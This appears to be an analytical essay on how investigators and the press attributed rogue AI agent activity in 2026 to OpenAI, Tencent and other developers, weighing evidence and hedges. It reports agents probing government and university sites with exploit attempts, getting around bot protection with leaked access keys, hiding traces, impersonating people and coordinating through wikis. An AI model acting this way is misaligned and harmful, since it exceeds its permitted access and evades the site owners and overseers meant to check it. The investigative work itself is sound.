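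Press coverage left readers with very different levels of confidence in these attributions. The Reuters story of 9 September by Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, opens with "AI agents unleashed by OpenAI". A day later, Axios reported that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company, because they could read the agents' posts but could not tell who was running the agents. The two stories may both be accurate, since they drew on partly different lists.

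OpenAI did little to clarify this. Axios wrote that the company had acknowledged only the German wiki, but Reuters's summary of its 5 September statement referred to "wiki sites" in the plural. OpenAI did not disclose how many websites its agents had used, and stressed that the episode was much less serious than the Hugging Face breach. In effect, it accepted some responsibility for the episode as a whole, but not for any particular site on the searchers' lists.

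### Three hacking attempts and two levels of confidence

Cable and colleagues handled the same problem more carefully in their report of 23 September. They left OpenAI out of the title and, in the opening paragraph, linked "at least some of this activity" to swarms that others had already attributed to the company.

The three hacking attempts in the report were all small. They targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, on 20 and 21 June. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* counts seven probes in New Mexico, where the agents were trying to get a photograph, and 12 exploit attempts at Data USA.

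Cable and colleagues tied the attempts on Data USA and the Australian agency to the wiki swarm, but not the attempt on the University of New Mexico. They could have included it, since it came two days before the one on Data USA and, by their account, the earlier wiki research had already shown agents interacting with all three sites. Mint was less cautious and included the university's site, which it called a "varsity" website, in its headline about OpenAI's agents.

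Investigators also separated the evidence by date. The stronger evidence begins on 6 March 2026, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried more elaborate methods each time a simpler one failed. From mid-April, thousands of requests used the same technique. They sought many of the same data sources as the wiki agents and stopped on the same day as those agents did. The March request is therefore three steps from OpenAI. It is linked to the April requests, which are linked to the wiki agents, and OpenAI has confirmed its link to those agents. The shared stop date makes the link between the April requests and the wiki agents unusually strong. The link between the single March request and the thousands in April depends on how distinctive the technique is.

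The requests from November 2025 were for theme-park history and Thai government data. They did not end in a sudden stop that would tie them to anything, and they are linked to the later activity mostly because both targeted the same sources. Someone interested in theme parks might have made some of them. Cable and colleagues marked each event on the timeline near the top of the report as either higher or moderate confidence, so even a reader who skipped the text would see the difference in confidence.

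In one less careful passage, the investigators suggested that the agents may have learned the behaviour over one or more training runs, starting with simple look-ups in November and getting more aggressive by June. They added that the evidence was consistent with this but did not prove it. The suggestion only makes sense if one developer's models were responsible throughout, which the report had not established for November.

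The attribution in the Australian case then received something close to an outside check. On the day Cable and colleagues published, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Mint reports that OpenAI had notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 13 days before that publication, so OpenAI was not relying only on their findings. It may have been following up the wiki report, which came out six days before the notice.

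The two accounts do not match exactly, however. The incident that Mint describes in detail happened on 18 June at the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, while Cable and colleagues had found an attempt on a different agency two days later. They fairly described the accounts as "likely overlapping". An official statement about Australian websites also does not confirm the attempt on Data USA, which is American.

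### An unmarked request among marked ones

Cable and colleagues published the US Department of Education traffic on 30 September. About one request in twenty had the "oai" tag, a stronger clue than any in the New Mexico case.

The report's title names no developer. In their account of the Education Department traffic, the investigators referred to "agents" throughout. They introduced the tag with "We also note" and used it to show which question the agents were answering, but did not say whether they attributed the requests to OpenAI. They discussed attribution explicitly in the Canadian section of the same report. In the American case, readers will probably conclude from the tag's three letters that the agents were OpenAI's, without learning how confident the investigators were of that.

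The attempted hack, which made the news, is also difficult to attribute. The hostile request that Cable and colleagues reproduce lacks the tag, as do the odd requests they list from the 40 seconds before it. The hostile request may well have come from the same agents as the tagged ones, since it went through the same archive on the same day to the same part of the department's website. But to blame whoever added the tag for the attempted hack, an investigator would need to show, for example, that tagged and untagged requests followed the same sequence of queries or that untagged ones began where tagged ones left off.

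The department said that it had observed no impact on its services. Huamani and Burke reported that OpenAI said its models had engaged with US government websites, which makes it more likely that the tag means what it appears to mean. However, "engaged with" could cover reading a public page as well as attacking one. Cable and colleagues found agents using aggressive methods on many American sites, including those of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and agencies in five states. They found no case in their data where the agents had reached information that wasn't already public.

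### Fifty-five websites in 48 hours

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, started from the premise that OpenAI was responsible. Its report, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), describes a 48-hour investigation of "reported rogue OpenAI agent activity" using only public data. The team worked over the weekend of 26 and 27 September, published initial findings on Monday 28 September and released the full report on Thursday 1 October. Smalley (2026) reported in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the agents had accessed data from 55 targeted sites, including the FBI's crime data explorer and the websites of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic.

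Majid and colleagues wrote that they had verified attempts at the Education Department but no successes, and that, as far as they knew, all the data the agents got from test versions of websites was public. They also warned that some records had been erased or become inaccessible, so public information could not rule out access to sensitive data. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that the firm said it could not establish whether the agents were covering their tracks on purpose or coping with the limits of a test.

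Investigators did not give the developer's identity the same scrutiny. If they start with one company's agents and look for similar traffic, they will attribute whatever they find to that company unless someone tries to show that some of it belongs elsewhere. This hardly matters for certain targets. For example, Majid and colleagues reproduce a message from the confirmed wiki, dated 21 June, in which an agent asks for the Australian prescription data that agents were also seeking through other services. The message strongly links that task to the known swarm during the same days.

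Other targets are less closely linked to the wiki agents. One of the requests they cite, to a development server of the UN's trade and development body, has an archive date of 23 April, a month before the wiki agents' first successful post. According to Cable and colleagues, thousands of similar requests were passing through urlquery.net at the time, so this one may well belong to the same cluster. But someone would have to make that argument for this request and then for each of the other sites, and 48 hours is not long to do that for 55 sites.

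Other developers were plausible candidates by then. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* mentions in passing that Anthropic, Meta and Google had since reported similar incidents. If those companies' agents had visited a few of the 55 sites, a search for OpenAI-like behaviour would probably have picked up those visits too.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was reviewing misaligned activity and notifying organisations when it identified potential impacts. It said most of the activity involved "routine research tasks". The Securities and Exchange Commission, another of the named organisations, said the agents had accessed no private information. Neither reply establishes which of the 55 attributions are right.

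### Reports that named nobody

Some investigators published findings without naming a developer. Among the agent incidents that others had already reported, Cable and colleagues list a hack of RubyGems, a public library of code packages for the Ruby programming language, between 5 May and 18 June. A separate record, OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026), is a 7 July entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. It classifies a RubyGems package called oaicx2721076 as malicious code, based on a report from the security firm ReversingLabs. The entry names no developer, although the "oai" at the start of the package's name might suggest one.

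Nothing in the entry connects the package with the hack that had ended 19 days earlier, and whoever uploads a package chooses its name. A swarm-hunter might still treat "oai" as a lead. The database's users have little need to know who wrote the package, because a programmer who has installed it needs to remove it either way.

The volunteers who write for Transluce had no such practical audience, but they also left out the developer's name when they didn't know it. They marked two October posts "Model and operator unknown", the one on the jazz recording and one on searches through five historical newspaper archives. The newspaper post's title begins "Potential new task behavior", which also leaves open whether this is a new kind of activity. The post on MiniMax, GLM and Grok named models because the researchers could connect the traffic to public benchmark runs.

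### How the attributions held up

| Case | Evidence for the attribution | Wording in title and body | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki, 4 September | Agents' names, Azure addresses, visits from OpenAI-related addresses, sudden stop | Title treats the link as fact; body has "appear to be" and "likely" | OpenAI confirmed it the next day |
| Further message-board sites, September | Shared strings, user names, timestamps and questions | Reuters names OpenAI in its headline; Axios reports most sites as untraced | OpenAI gave no site-by-site answer |
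| Australian statistics agency, 23 September | Same targets, tactics and timing as the wiki swarm | No developer in title; Cable and colleagues "directly link" it | OpenAI acknowledged an incident that probably overlaps |
| Data USA, 23 September | Same targets, tactics and timing as the wiki swarm | As above | Open |
| University of New Mexico, 23 September | Similar conduct in the same week | Reported without a direct link to OpenAI | Open |
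| Earlier requests, from November 2025 | Shared data sources; from March also a shared technique | March called stronger, November weaker | Open |
| US Department of Education, 30 September | "oai" tag on about one request in twenty | No developer in title; Cable and colleagues mention the tag without comment | OpenAI said its models had engaged with US government sites |
| 55 websites, 1 October | Resemblance to reported OpenAI activity | No developer in title; Majid and colleagues name OpenAI in the first sentence | OpenAI replied in general terms |
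| RubyGems package, 7 July | "oai" in the package's name | OSV names no developer | Nobody to confirm or deny |
| Volunteer posts, October | None claimed | "Model and operator unknown" | Nobody to confirm or deny |

Every settled attribution was correct, so the record looks excellent at first. OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident outright and the Australian incident in substance. In its quoted replies to these reports, it complained about not seeing the wiki report beforehand, denied that lawyers had pressured staff, and played down the seriousness of the activity, but it did not claim that investigators had blamed it for another company's agents.

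The unsettled attributions are probably less reliable than the confirmed ones. The wiki case was the best documented, with a visitor log, thousands of signed posts and, by the time OpenAI spoke, OpenAI employees talking to Reuters. A company under pressure will confirm what it can no longer plausibly leave unanswered, so the cases it confirms are those in which investigators were least likely to be wrong. They are little evidence for an attribution that links a site to OpenAI by a similar user name.

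Wrong attributions are also unlikely to be exposed. If OpenAI were wrongly named, it would have to search an enormous store of records before it could deny responsibility. And if it denied responsibility for one website and then declined to comment on another, people would treat the second answer as an admission. Its safest policy is therefore to give the same general reply to every attribution, right or wrong. The company whose agents were actually responsible has no reason to come forward.

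An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose investigators name a company in 20 cases and are right in 14, or 70%. The company confirms half of the 14 and publicly refutes one of the other six. Investigators were right in seven of the eight settled cases, so they appear to be 88% accurate. If the company refutes nothing, they appear never to be wrong. An outsider who sees seven confirmations and one refutation in 20 cases can infer only that the accuracy is between 35% (if all the unsettled attributions are wrong) and 95% (if they are all right). The published replies barely narrow the range for Asymmetric's 55 websites.

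The successes aren't independent of one another either. Investigators used the confirmed wiki to recognise the Australian activity, and Majid and colleagues built on both. If an early comparison was wrong, the mistake will have carried over into later ones. All the confirmations concern OpenAI, so they don't show how often investigators would correctly recognise another developer's agents.

A company's public silence is weak evidence that it hasn't confirmed a case. Nolan explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious ones within two. These reports go to the regulator, not the public, so OpenAI might have confirmed other cases this way without investigators knowing.

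Better tests are possible. According to Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, Zainab Ali Majid pointed out that OpenAI has the main access to its agents' recorded reasoning, while the affected organisations have some records of their own. The owners of the 55 websites could each disclose whether OpenAI has notified them. Developers could give investigators a sealed set of logs from several companies' agents, including some that the investigators had never encountered, and count how many logs the investigators labelled correctly.

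An outside reviewer could also pick ten of the 55 sites at random and have OpenAI check its records for them under supervision, so that the company couldn't choose which cases get an answer. Ten is a small sample, though. If 13 of the 55 attributions were wrong, a random ten would still include none of the wrong ones about one time in 20.

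## How can the obvious name be wrong?

By October 2026 investigators knew roughly how OpenAI's agents behaved on the web. The agents asked obscure questions and reached pages through public services such as urlquery.net. The next large group of agents investigators found did the same, but some of them called themselves Claude, the model developed by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Their code was running on the cloud platform of Tencent, a Chinese technology company that develops its own models under the name Hunyuan, or Hy. An investigator could have named OpenAI based on the agents' behavior, Anthropic based on the name some of them used, or Tencent based on where their code ran, but all three answers would probably have been wrong.

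### Agents that asked about zoo entrances

Swarmchasers volunteers published their first findings, *We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), on 4 October, while the agents were still active. The full report, *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), followed ten days later. It describes more than 2,600 attempts between 28 September and 8 October to extract data from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. News agencies gave the total as 2,818.

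The agents were looking for the share of Amap's users who navigated to each entrance of a park, museum, zoo or hospital. For Chengdu Zoo, the shares were 71% for the north gate, 23% for the east gate and 6% for the southeast gate. When Amap blocked them, the agents tried to get around its bot protection, and some used access keys that other people had left exposed in public code. Most attempts failed, but TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* reports that one exposed key returned real data and that the researchers couldn't tell whose account had paid for it.

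On the busiest day, 4 October, the researchers counted 1,810 scans covering 213 places, with up to 14 runs active at once. They found no sign that the agents communicated with each other, so they called the group a fleet, not a swarm.

### Why not OpenAI?

An investigator who relied on shared tactics would have suspected OpenAI. The fleet used the same link-checking service as the agents that Cable and colleagues had linked to the company, and its questions were just as obscure. The fleet's first scans came three days after OpenAI disclosed that it had paused tool use by its most capable models. Perez and colleagues put this coincidence at the top of their key findings. Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026) reports that they found no direct connection between the two events, but a reader who saw only the key findings could have taken the dates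 as a hint of OpenAI's involvement.

The network addresses made it unlikely that OpenAI was the developer. Nearly all the edits on the German wiki had come from Microsoft's cloud, whereas this fleet ran its code on Tencent's.

The case therefore makes shared tactics weaker evidence in other cases, including the Canadian one. But the fleet appeared five days after Cable and colleagues published, and its agents could search the web, so the case doesn't conclusively show that another company's agents would discover these methods independently.

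### Why probably not Claude?

The label "claude" appeared on 211 of the 2,048 scans up to 4 October. A few days later, agents also identified themselves as Claude in writing. The researchers had included text hidden from human readers in their preliminary report, inviting agents to write to an inbox. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* quotes one reply: "Model: Claude (Anthropic), running in Claude Code." Claude Code is Anthropic's programming harness, software in which a model writes and runs code. Another agent told a New York Times reporter that it was a single Claude assistant answering a factual question for a user, according to the translation in Infobae. When the researchers asked a third agent which model it was, it replied only that it was an automated research agent.

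The researchers doubted the claim partly because, in a comparison with several models, the agents' coding style resembled that of Tencent's Hy4 and of GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that one classifier gave Claude 0% and that a second also ranked Hy4 first.

They also asked an earlier Tencent model, Hy3, which model it was and who had trained it. It answered that it was Claude in 29 of 36 attempts, or 81%. If Claude gives its own name every time, it is only about 1.2 times as likely as Hy3 to answer "I am Claude", so that answer is almost no evidence of which of the two models gave it.

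Later findings undermined another argument that the agents were not Claude. In the preliminary tests, Claude models never put their own name in a tag, so a "claude" tag looked like a sign of some other model. In the full report, Eicher and colleagues found that Claude does use its name in a tag once it has mentioned the name earlier in the conversation. Their conclusion also became more cautious. The preliminary report called the fleet "almost certainly not Claude", while the full report called the agents' self-identification "likely mistaken".

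The researchers considered two explanations for the mistake. They thought it more likely that Tencent had given the agents the instructions from Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to identify itself as Claude Code. Any model that follows those instructions will give the wrong name, even if it would otherwise identify itself correctly. The other explanation, which The New York Times called more remote, is that Tencent was evaluating models whose developers had trained them on text written by Claude, a process known as distillation.

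Borrowed instructions explain the agents' wording better. A model that had picked up the name from its training data might well call itself Claude, but it would have less reason to add that it was running in Claude Code. Both explanations could be true. Distillation is also a more serious allegation, because US officials have long accused Chinese companies of copying American models this way. Anyone who suggests it to explain a stray label is making a second accusation on very little evidence.

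### What tied the fleet to Tencent?

The agents' programs sent their results to online inboxes, and public records show which network address created each inbox. Early on, 15 of the 16 readable inboxes had been created from Tencent Cloud addresses. The other was created from Iraq and looked like the work of a person. By the time of the full report, the researchers had traced all 17 inboxes they inspected to Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong, according to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* This identified the host, but Perez and colleagues cautioned that "Tencent Cloud is open to anyone."

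The evidence about the operator came from nine requests that the agents' own code sent to the inboxes. Each contained the name of a relay, "hysandbox-ats", which appears in no public documentation. "Hy" is Tencent's abbreviation for Hunyuan. Whoever runs a relay chooses its name, so the name is a form of self-identification, although the operator had little reason to expect outsiders to read it. One request arrived a second after its inbox was created and 35 seconds before the inbox's address appeared anywhere public. A stranger could hardly have sent it, so the relay almost certainly belonged to the system the agents were working in.

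Other evidence was weaker. Tencent holds a security certificate for web addresses containing "hysandbox", but those addresses lead to servers in Beijing, and nothing ties them directly to the relay. A separate team's tests suggested the fleet was not using the sandbox that Tencent Cloud sells to customers, at least not in its standard mode. That would make an ordinary customer less likely to be running the fleet, but the Swarmchasers had not reviewed the tests.

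On 7 October an agent wrote to the researchers that it was running in a "Tencent hysandbox". It may have been repeating what it had read rather than independently confirming the name. The preliminary report had published the relay's name three days earlier, and the agent had found the researchers' inbox through hidden text in that report.

Perez and colleagues concluded from the addresses, the relay's name and the style of the code that the fleet was "likely from Tencent Hy". The Brazilian magazine Exame was more reserved the next day, reporting in *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) that anyone could rent the cloud, that the relay's name was self-declared and that no record identified the model.

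### Tencent's reply

The researchers had sent Tencent questions, and the company responded publicly on 16 October, two days after the full report. Its Hunyuan unit posted on X that the agents were being used to evaluate third-party models and had browsed the web in ways the unit did not intend. The Indian Express article *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that the unit said the activity did not originate from Hunyuan models and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. Alibaba declined to comment.

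Tencent thus admitted being the operator but denied being the developer. The admission is credible because a company has little to gain from inventing it. The denial, which no outsider has checked, deserves more caution because it shifts some of the blame to other companies and Tencent did not name the models.

The obvious name can be plausible and still be wrong. A sandbox's name shows who runs the environment, not whose models the agents used, and a team that builds a model will often test competitors' models for comparison. Lianhe Zaobao's *国际机构报告：AI代理从腾讯云沙盒“越狱”入侵高德系统*, which relays Bloomberg's coverage of the full report, notes that Tencent's staff also study third-party models, so nobody could tell which model was involved.

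If the denial is true, the comparison of coding styles ranked the wrong model first. GLM was the other close match, but that is not enough to name Zhipu, because the researchers may not have tested the right model.

Tencent's reply also slightly weakens the case against Claude being the model. Claude is a third-party model to Tencent too, and Hy3's tendency to call itself Claude can't explain the labels if no Hunyuan model was running. Claude is still an unlikely candidate because its code looked so different and because Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would no longer serve companies under Chinese control. But the researchers' later wording, "likely mistaken", now fits the evidence better than "almost certainly".

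| Role | Best answer after Tencent's reply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Tencent Cloud | Addresses that created the inboxes |
| Operator | Tencent | Its own statement, supported by the relay's name |
| Harness | Unknown, perhaps with instructions copied from Claude Code | The agents' wording |
| Developer | Unknown; Tencent denies that it was Hunyuan | Small style tests and an unchecked denial |

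### What one name would have got wrong

A report that named only Claude would have sent everyone to Anthropic, which probably had no records of the runs. It would also have left out Tencent, the company that could stop the runs.

A report that named only Tencent would have been right about the operator and the host, but many readers would have concluded that Tencent's own models had misbehaved. Some coverage shows how easily this happens. World Journal's *標識自己為「Claude Code」…紐時：騰訊AI加入「失控」大軍* said in its headline that "Tencent AI" had joined the ranks of out-of-control AI. Tom's Hardware correctly wrote in its headline that the fleet was "likely from Chinese firm Tencent", but its first sentence said the fleet was "likely using Tencent's Hy models", which Tencent denies.

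The word "Chinese" caused a similar problem. The New York Times described the agents as Chinese-made, but third-party models could have come from anywhere. In the titles of the two Swarmchasers reports, "Chinese" could refer to the models, the operator, the host or the places the agents were asking about.

Naming Tencent next to Alibaba might also lead a reader to suspect industrial espionage, because the companies are rivals and several outlets mentioned the rivalry. However, TechRadar reports that on 30 September the fleet also targeted a dashboard of cancer statistics from British Columbia. The combination of Chinese zoo entrances and Canadian cancer rates looks much more like a set of test questions than espionage.

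### Public benchmark runs

In the Amap case, outsiders eventually learned who the operator was but not which models it was running. By contrast, a volunteer post that Transluce published on 14 October identifies the agents that tried to get past registration and bot checks at the EPA as MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5, but Transluce's summary of the post names no operator. The models come from three developers: MiniMax and Zhipu in China and xAI in the United States.

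The developers may have had nothing to do with the runs. A single evaluator comparing several models would explain this mixture of names better than three companies happening to test their models on the same website. Zhipu also releases GLM 5.2 openly, so other people can run it on their own computers, and Zhipu would have no logs of those runs. Hugging Face used the model to contain the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. "Zhipu's agents targeted the EPA" would therefore be a poor summary even if every identification of GLM were correct.

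Zhipu may still share the blame for what GLM did, depending on how other models behave in the same setup. If GLM tried to get past the EPA's bot check in, say, 40% of runs and most other models did so in 2%, Zhipu would have a problem to explain. If every other model tried about as often as GLM, the evaluator would have more to fix than any one developer.

The test question itself can also leave an agent with few honest options, as TechRadar pointed out about Tencent's evaluation. If only Amap displays the answer and a sandboxed agent has no legitimate way through Amap's defences, the agent can hardly answer correctly without breaking the rules. A well-designed test would give credit to an agent that reported it could not get the data. An operator that rewards only correct answers is partly responsible for what the agents do to find them.

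### Cloudflare and Perplexity

An investigator can be right that a company did something and still attribute too much traffic to it, as an earlier dispute shows. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects and delivers many websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of crawling sites covertly. Some of Cloudflare's customers had prohibited Perplexity from crawling their sites but believed it was still getting their content.

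Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had listed and told all bots to keep out. It then asked Perplexity's service about the sites and received details of their contents. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a second visitor appeared that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and used other network addresses. When Cloudflare blocked that visitor too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer. Cloudflare put the declared traffic at 20 to 25 million requests a day and the disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

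Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused Perplexity's traffic with that of Browserbase, a company that rents out automated browsers. It said that it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase and that other customers made the remaining millions. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is different from crawling the web to build an index.

These answers address different parts of the accusation. If Perplexity was right about Browserbase, Cloudflare had overstated the disguised traffic at least 67-fold (3 million against 45,000). That would be a serious misattribution, of the kind to expect when an investigator recognises a host's browsers and assumes that one customer is responsible for all of them. But that error would not explain how Perplexity could describe websites that disallowed all bots. Perplexity answered that part with its argument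 about user requests, which concerns the rules for such visits, not who made them.

The companies never reconciled their figures in public, and no independent reviewer decided between them. Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity's service obtained content from the test sites. The claim about millions of requests depends on Cloudflare's fingerprinting, which outsiders could not check.

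### False clues planted on purpose

Nobody in these cases seems to have tried to frame another company, but whoever carried out a cyberattack in February 2018 did try to frame other hackers. Malware later called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the computer systems of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. Researchers soon found similarities between the malware and the work of North Korean and Chinese hacking groups.

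The best clue to who made Olympic Destroyer seemed to be a record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in the files they build, listing the versions used. It was identical to the record in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky then found that the tools listed were too old to have built Olympic Destroyer's code, so somebody must have copied the record from the North Korean malware. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged officers of Russia's military intelligence service over the Olympic Destroyer attack, and the British government said the service had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

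The forgery shows why a very specific match can be weaker evidence than it looks. If there is even a 1% chance that a different attacker would forge the clue, the likelihood ratio can't be much higher than 100, even if the odds of an accidental match are one in a million or lower.

There is no public evidence that anyone has planted another developer's name in an agent's traffic to frame that developer. In two of the closest cases, agents impersonated Epoch AI's staff and the Kimi chatbot appeared to fetch pages while posing as ordinary browsers, but neither was trying to pass as another developer's agent. In a third, the "claude" labels did suggest another developer, but borrowed instructions are enough to explain them.

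An outsider interfered with evidence in the Amap case. Perez and colleagues report that on 5 October a third party left a note in one of the fleet's inboxes, citing their findings and telling the operator to change its infrastructure. The fleet paused 38 minutes later. An investigator could have mistaken the note for a message between agents and the pause for a response to it. But the note apparently changed nothing, since the fleet went back to using the same inbox and created new ones only after it was full.

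Framing a developer would be far easier than forging the record in Olympic Destroyer, because anyone can write "claude" in a tag. A culprit could also run another company's actual model. The writing style and habits would be that model's own, and an investigator who identified the model correctly would still blame the wrong company for the attack.

### Checks that would have caught the errors

To check the "claude" labels, an investigator can give several models the same task, with and without Claude Code's instructions, and count how often each uses the name. The Swarmchasers' tests with Hy3 were a good start. Anthropic could also search its records for requests about the entrances of the same Chinese parks on the same days. A match would identify the model, but finding none would not rule out Claude, because customers can also use it through other companies' clouds.

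Asking which models the sandbox's owner might be running would have done more to prevent the mistake about Hunyuan than laboratory work. If the answer includes other companies' models, the evidence supports naming the operator and leaving the developer blank. Style tests should also include a "none of these" option. For the benchmark runs, investigators could check whether the same questions appear in traffic from other developers' models. If they do, investigators should look for an evaluator before blaming the developers.

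Cloudflare could have separated Perplexity's requests from those of Browserbase's other customers by planting different canary tokens for each visitor, as Seiden and colleagues later did. Browserbase's customer records could have provided a second check.

Planted clues are harder to catch, but a forger has to make them consistent with all the other evidence. Kaspersky found the inconsistency by comparing the record with the program around it. An investigator can likewise compare an agent's label with its network addresses, working hours and internal host names, and give most weight to details that nobody outside the operator could have known at the time. Keeping one such detail out of the first report also helps. If the Swarmchasers had not published the name "hysandbox-ats", an agent's mention of it three days later would have been new evidence.

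## What harm does a hedged naming do?

Most people who hear about an investigator's report see only a headline or a short news story, so a hedge protects the named company only if journalists repeat it and readers give it the weight the investigator intended. The press handled the hedges in Transluce's two September reports very differently.

### How the hedges fared in the press

Cable and colleagues left OpenAI out of the title of their 23 September report and directly linked only two of the three hacking attempts to its agents, but five outlets that covered the report put the company in their headlines. Kovacs (2026) did so in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, but the summary line attributed the probing to "rogue AI agents" and mentioned OpenAI only in connection with the intrusion that Australia had disclosed. In the harshest headline, *OpenAI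 dejó vía libre a su IA para hackear a gobiernos*, elDiarioAR wrote that OpenAI gave its AI free rein to hack governments and universities for months, which sounds like a decision the company made.

These headlines had some justification. On the day the report came out, the Australian prime minister blamed OpenAI's agents for a break-in. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. But the headlines also covered activity that nobody had confirmed, and the articles under them differed in how much doubt they expressed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) blamed OpenAI's agents for all three attempts in its first sentence and quoted the "two of the three" qualification further down. The table compares it with coverage from elDiarioAR and Mint, and with Nolan's *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*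 (2026).

| Source | New Mexico attempt | November 2025 activity | September 2026 activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable and colleagues | No direct link to OpenAI's agents | "Less confident" that the same agents were involved | "Similar activity", no developer named |
| Help Net Security | OpenAI's, with the qualification later | Keeps the lower confidence | "Similar activity" |
| Nolan | OpenAI's, but with a direct connection only for the other two | "Weaker evidence" | "Similar activity" in the text, OpenAI's in the headline |
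| elDiarioAR | OpenAI's | Conduct "could" have started then | A sign that OpenAI had not switched its agents off |
| Mint | Says two of the incidents "may" be OpenAI's | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All three outlets that mentioned November kept some doubt about it, perhaps because Cable and colleagues had opened the paragraph with the words "weaker evidence" in bold. Outlets were worse at preserving the qualification about New Mexico, which a journalist could notice only by seeing that a sentence about two attempts left out the third. Mint made the opposite mistake in its text, expressing less certainty about the other two attempts than the investigators had.

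Nolan's account made the March activity sound more serious. Cable and colleagues were fairly confident that agents had been active since 6 March, but they described those agents as finding creative ways around access limits. The hacking attempts came in May and June. Nolan wrote that Transluce had "strong evidence" that OpenAI's agents may have been trying to hack websites as far back as March. This extended the confidence that some agent was active to claims about whose agent it was and what it was doing.

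The September activity probably did OpenAI the most damage. According to Nolan, it seemed to involve unsuccessful attempts to hack a cryptocurrency exchange and trade cryptocurrency. The headline said that OpenAI's agents "may still have been active in recent weeks", which expresses doubt about when the agents were active but not about whose they were. The article added that continued activity would suggest OpenAI had failed to contain its agents, despite the stricter controls it announced on 18 August. That follows only if the September agents were OpenAI's. elDiarioAR dropped this condition and wrote that the investigation indicated OpenAI had not disconnected its agents even after the Hugging Face attack. An uncertain attribution was therefore used to support a second accusation, that OpenAI's safety measures had failed.

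Nolan also connected the Australian and Data USA attempts to the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. Cable and colleagues had connected them to the wiki swarm, which collusion.wiki describes as probably separate from the Hugging Face one. The mistake doesn't change which company is named, but it ties two minor incidents to OpenAI's most serious one.

### A disclaimer that survived

Coverage of the Canadian case a week later was much more careful. Eight outlets left OpenAI out of their headlines. Five of them also said in the article that the link to OpenAI was unconfirmed: The Canadian Press, Digital Trends, Global News (*An AI agent tried to hack Canadian government website, researchers say*), TechRadar (*AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites*) and TRT Haber (*Yapay zeka ajanlarının Kanada devlet sistemine sızma girişiminde bulunduğu açıklandı*).

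The summary lines of the other three articles were worse. The one on Reuters' *AI Agents Tried To Hack A Canadian Government Website, Research Firm Says* (2026) quoted the part of a sentence that noted a resemblance to OpenAI's earlier activity but omitted the disclaimer in that sentence. The line on Nichols's article for the Canadian technology site BetaKit used the phrase "OpenAI-style attempts". The line on Constantin's *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada’s national archive* (2026) included the words "OpenAI is reviewing" without explaining why OpenAI would have anything to review. Social media and search engines often show these lines under the headline, so many people see them without opening the article.

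Four of the five careful articles partly undercut their caution by also mentioning OpenAI's break-in in Australia. The Canadian Press was the exception. Digital Trends mentioned it under the heading "A pattern that keeps on repeating". TRT Haber reported that researchers could not verify OpenAI's involvement, then described the case as part of a rise in incidents involving agents linked to OpenAI. Global News wrote that it was "not yet clear whose AI agent" was responsible, but compared the tactics with those "OpenAI has used in previous hacks", which suggests that the company chose them.

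Wording may explain some of the improvement. Transluce put its disclaimer about Canada at the start of the sentence that named OpenAI, so a journalist who quoted the whole sentence would include the disclaimer. But the facts also differed, since no government had blamed OpenAI for the Canadian requests. A non-random sample of thirteen headlines can't separate the two explanations.

Reports about American government websites fell between these extremes because they mixed confirmed and unconfirmed activity. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents visited sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department, and said the agents had read only public information. It was still investigating the attempted hack of the Education Department. Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026) covered all of this under a headline saying that OpenAI's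 agents had accessed government sites without authorisation, and mentioned only late in the article that Transluce could not attribute every record to the company. The Insider, a Russian-language outlet, wrote that the agents behind the Education Department attempt were "presumably" linked to OpenAI and that some of the other activity could not be clearly tied to the company. It included these doubts in an article about as short as Exame's, so lack of space is a poor reason to leave them out.

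### How readers interpret a hedge

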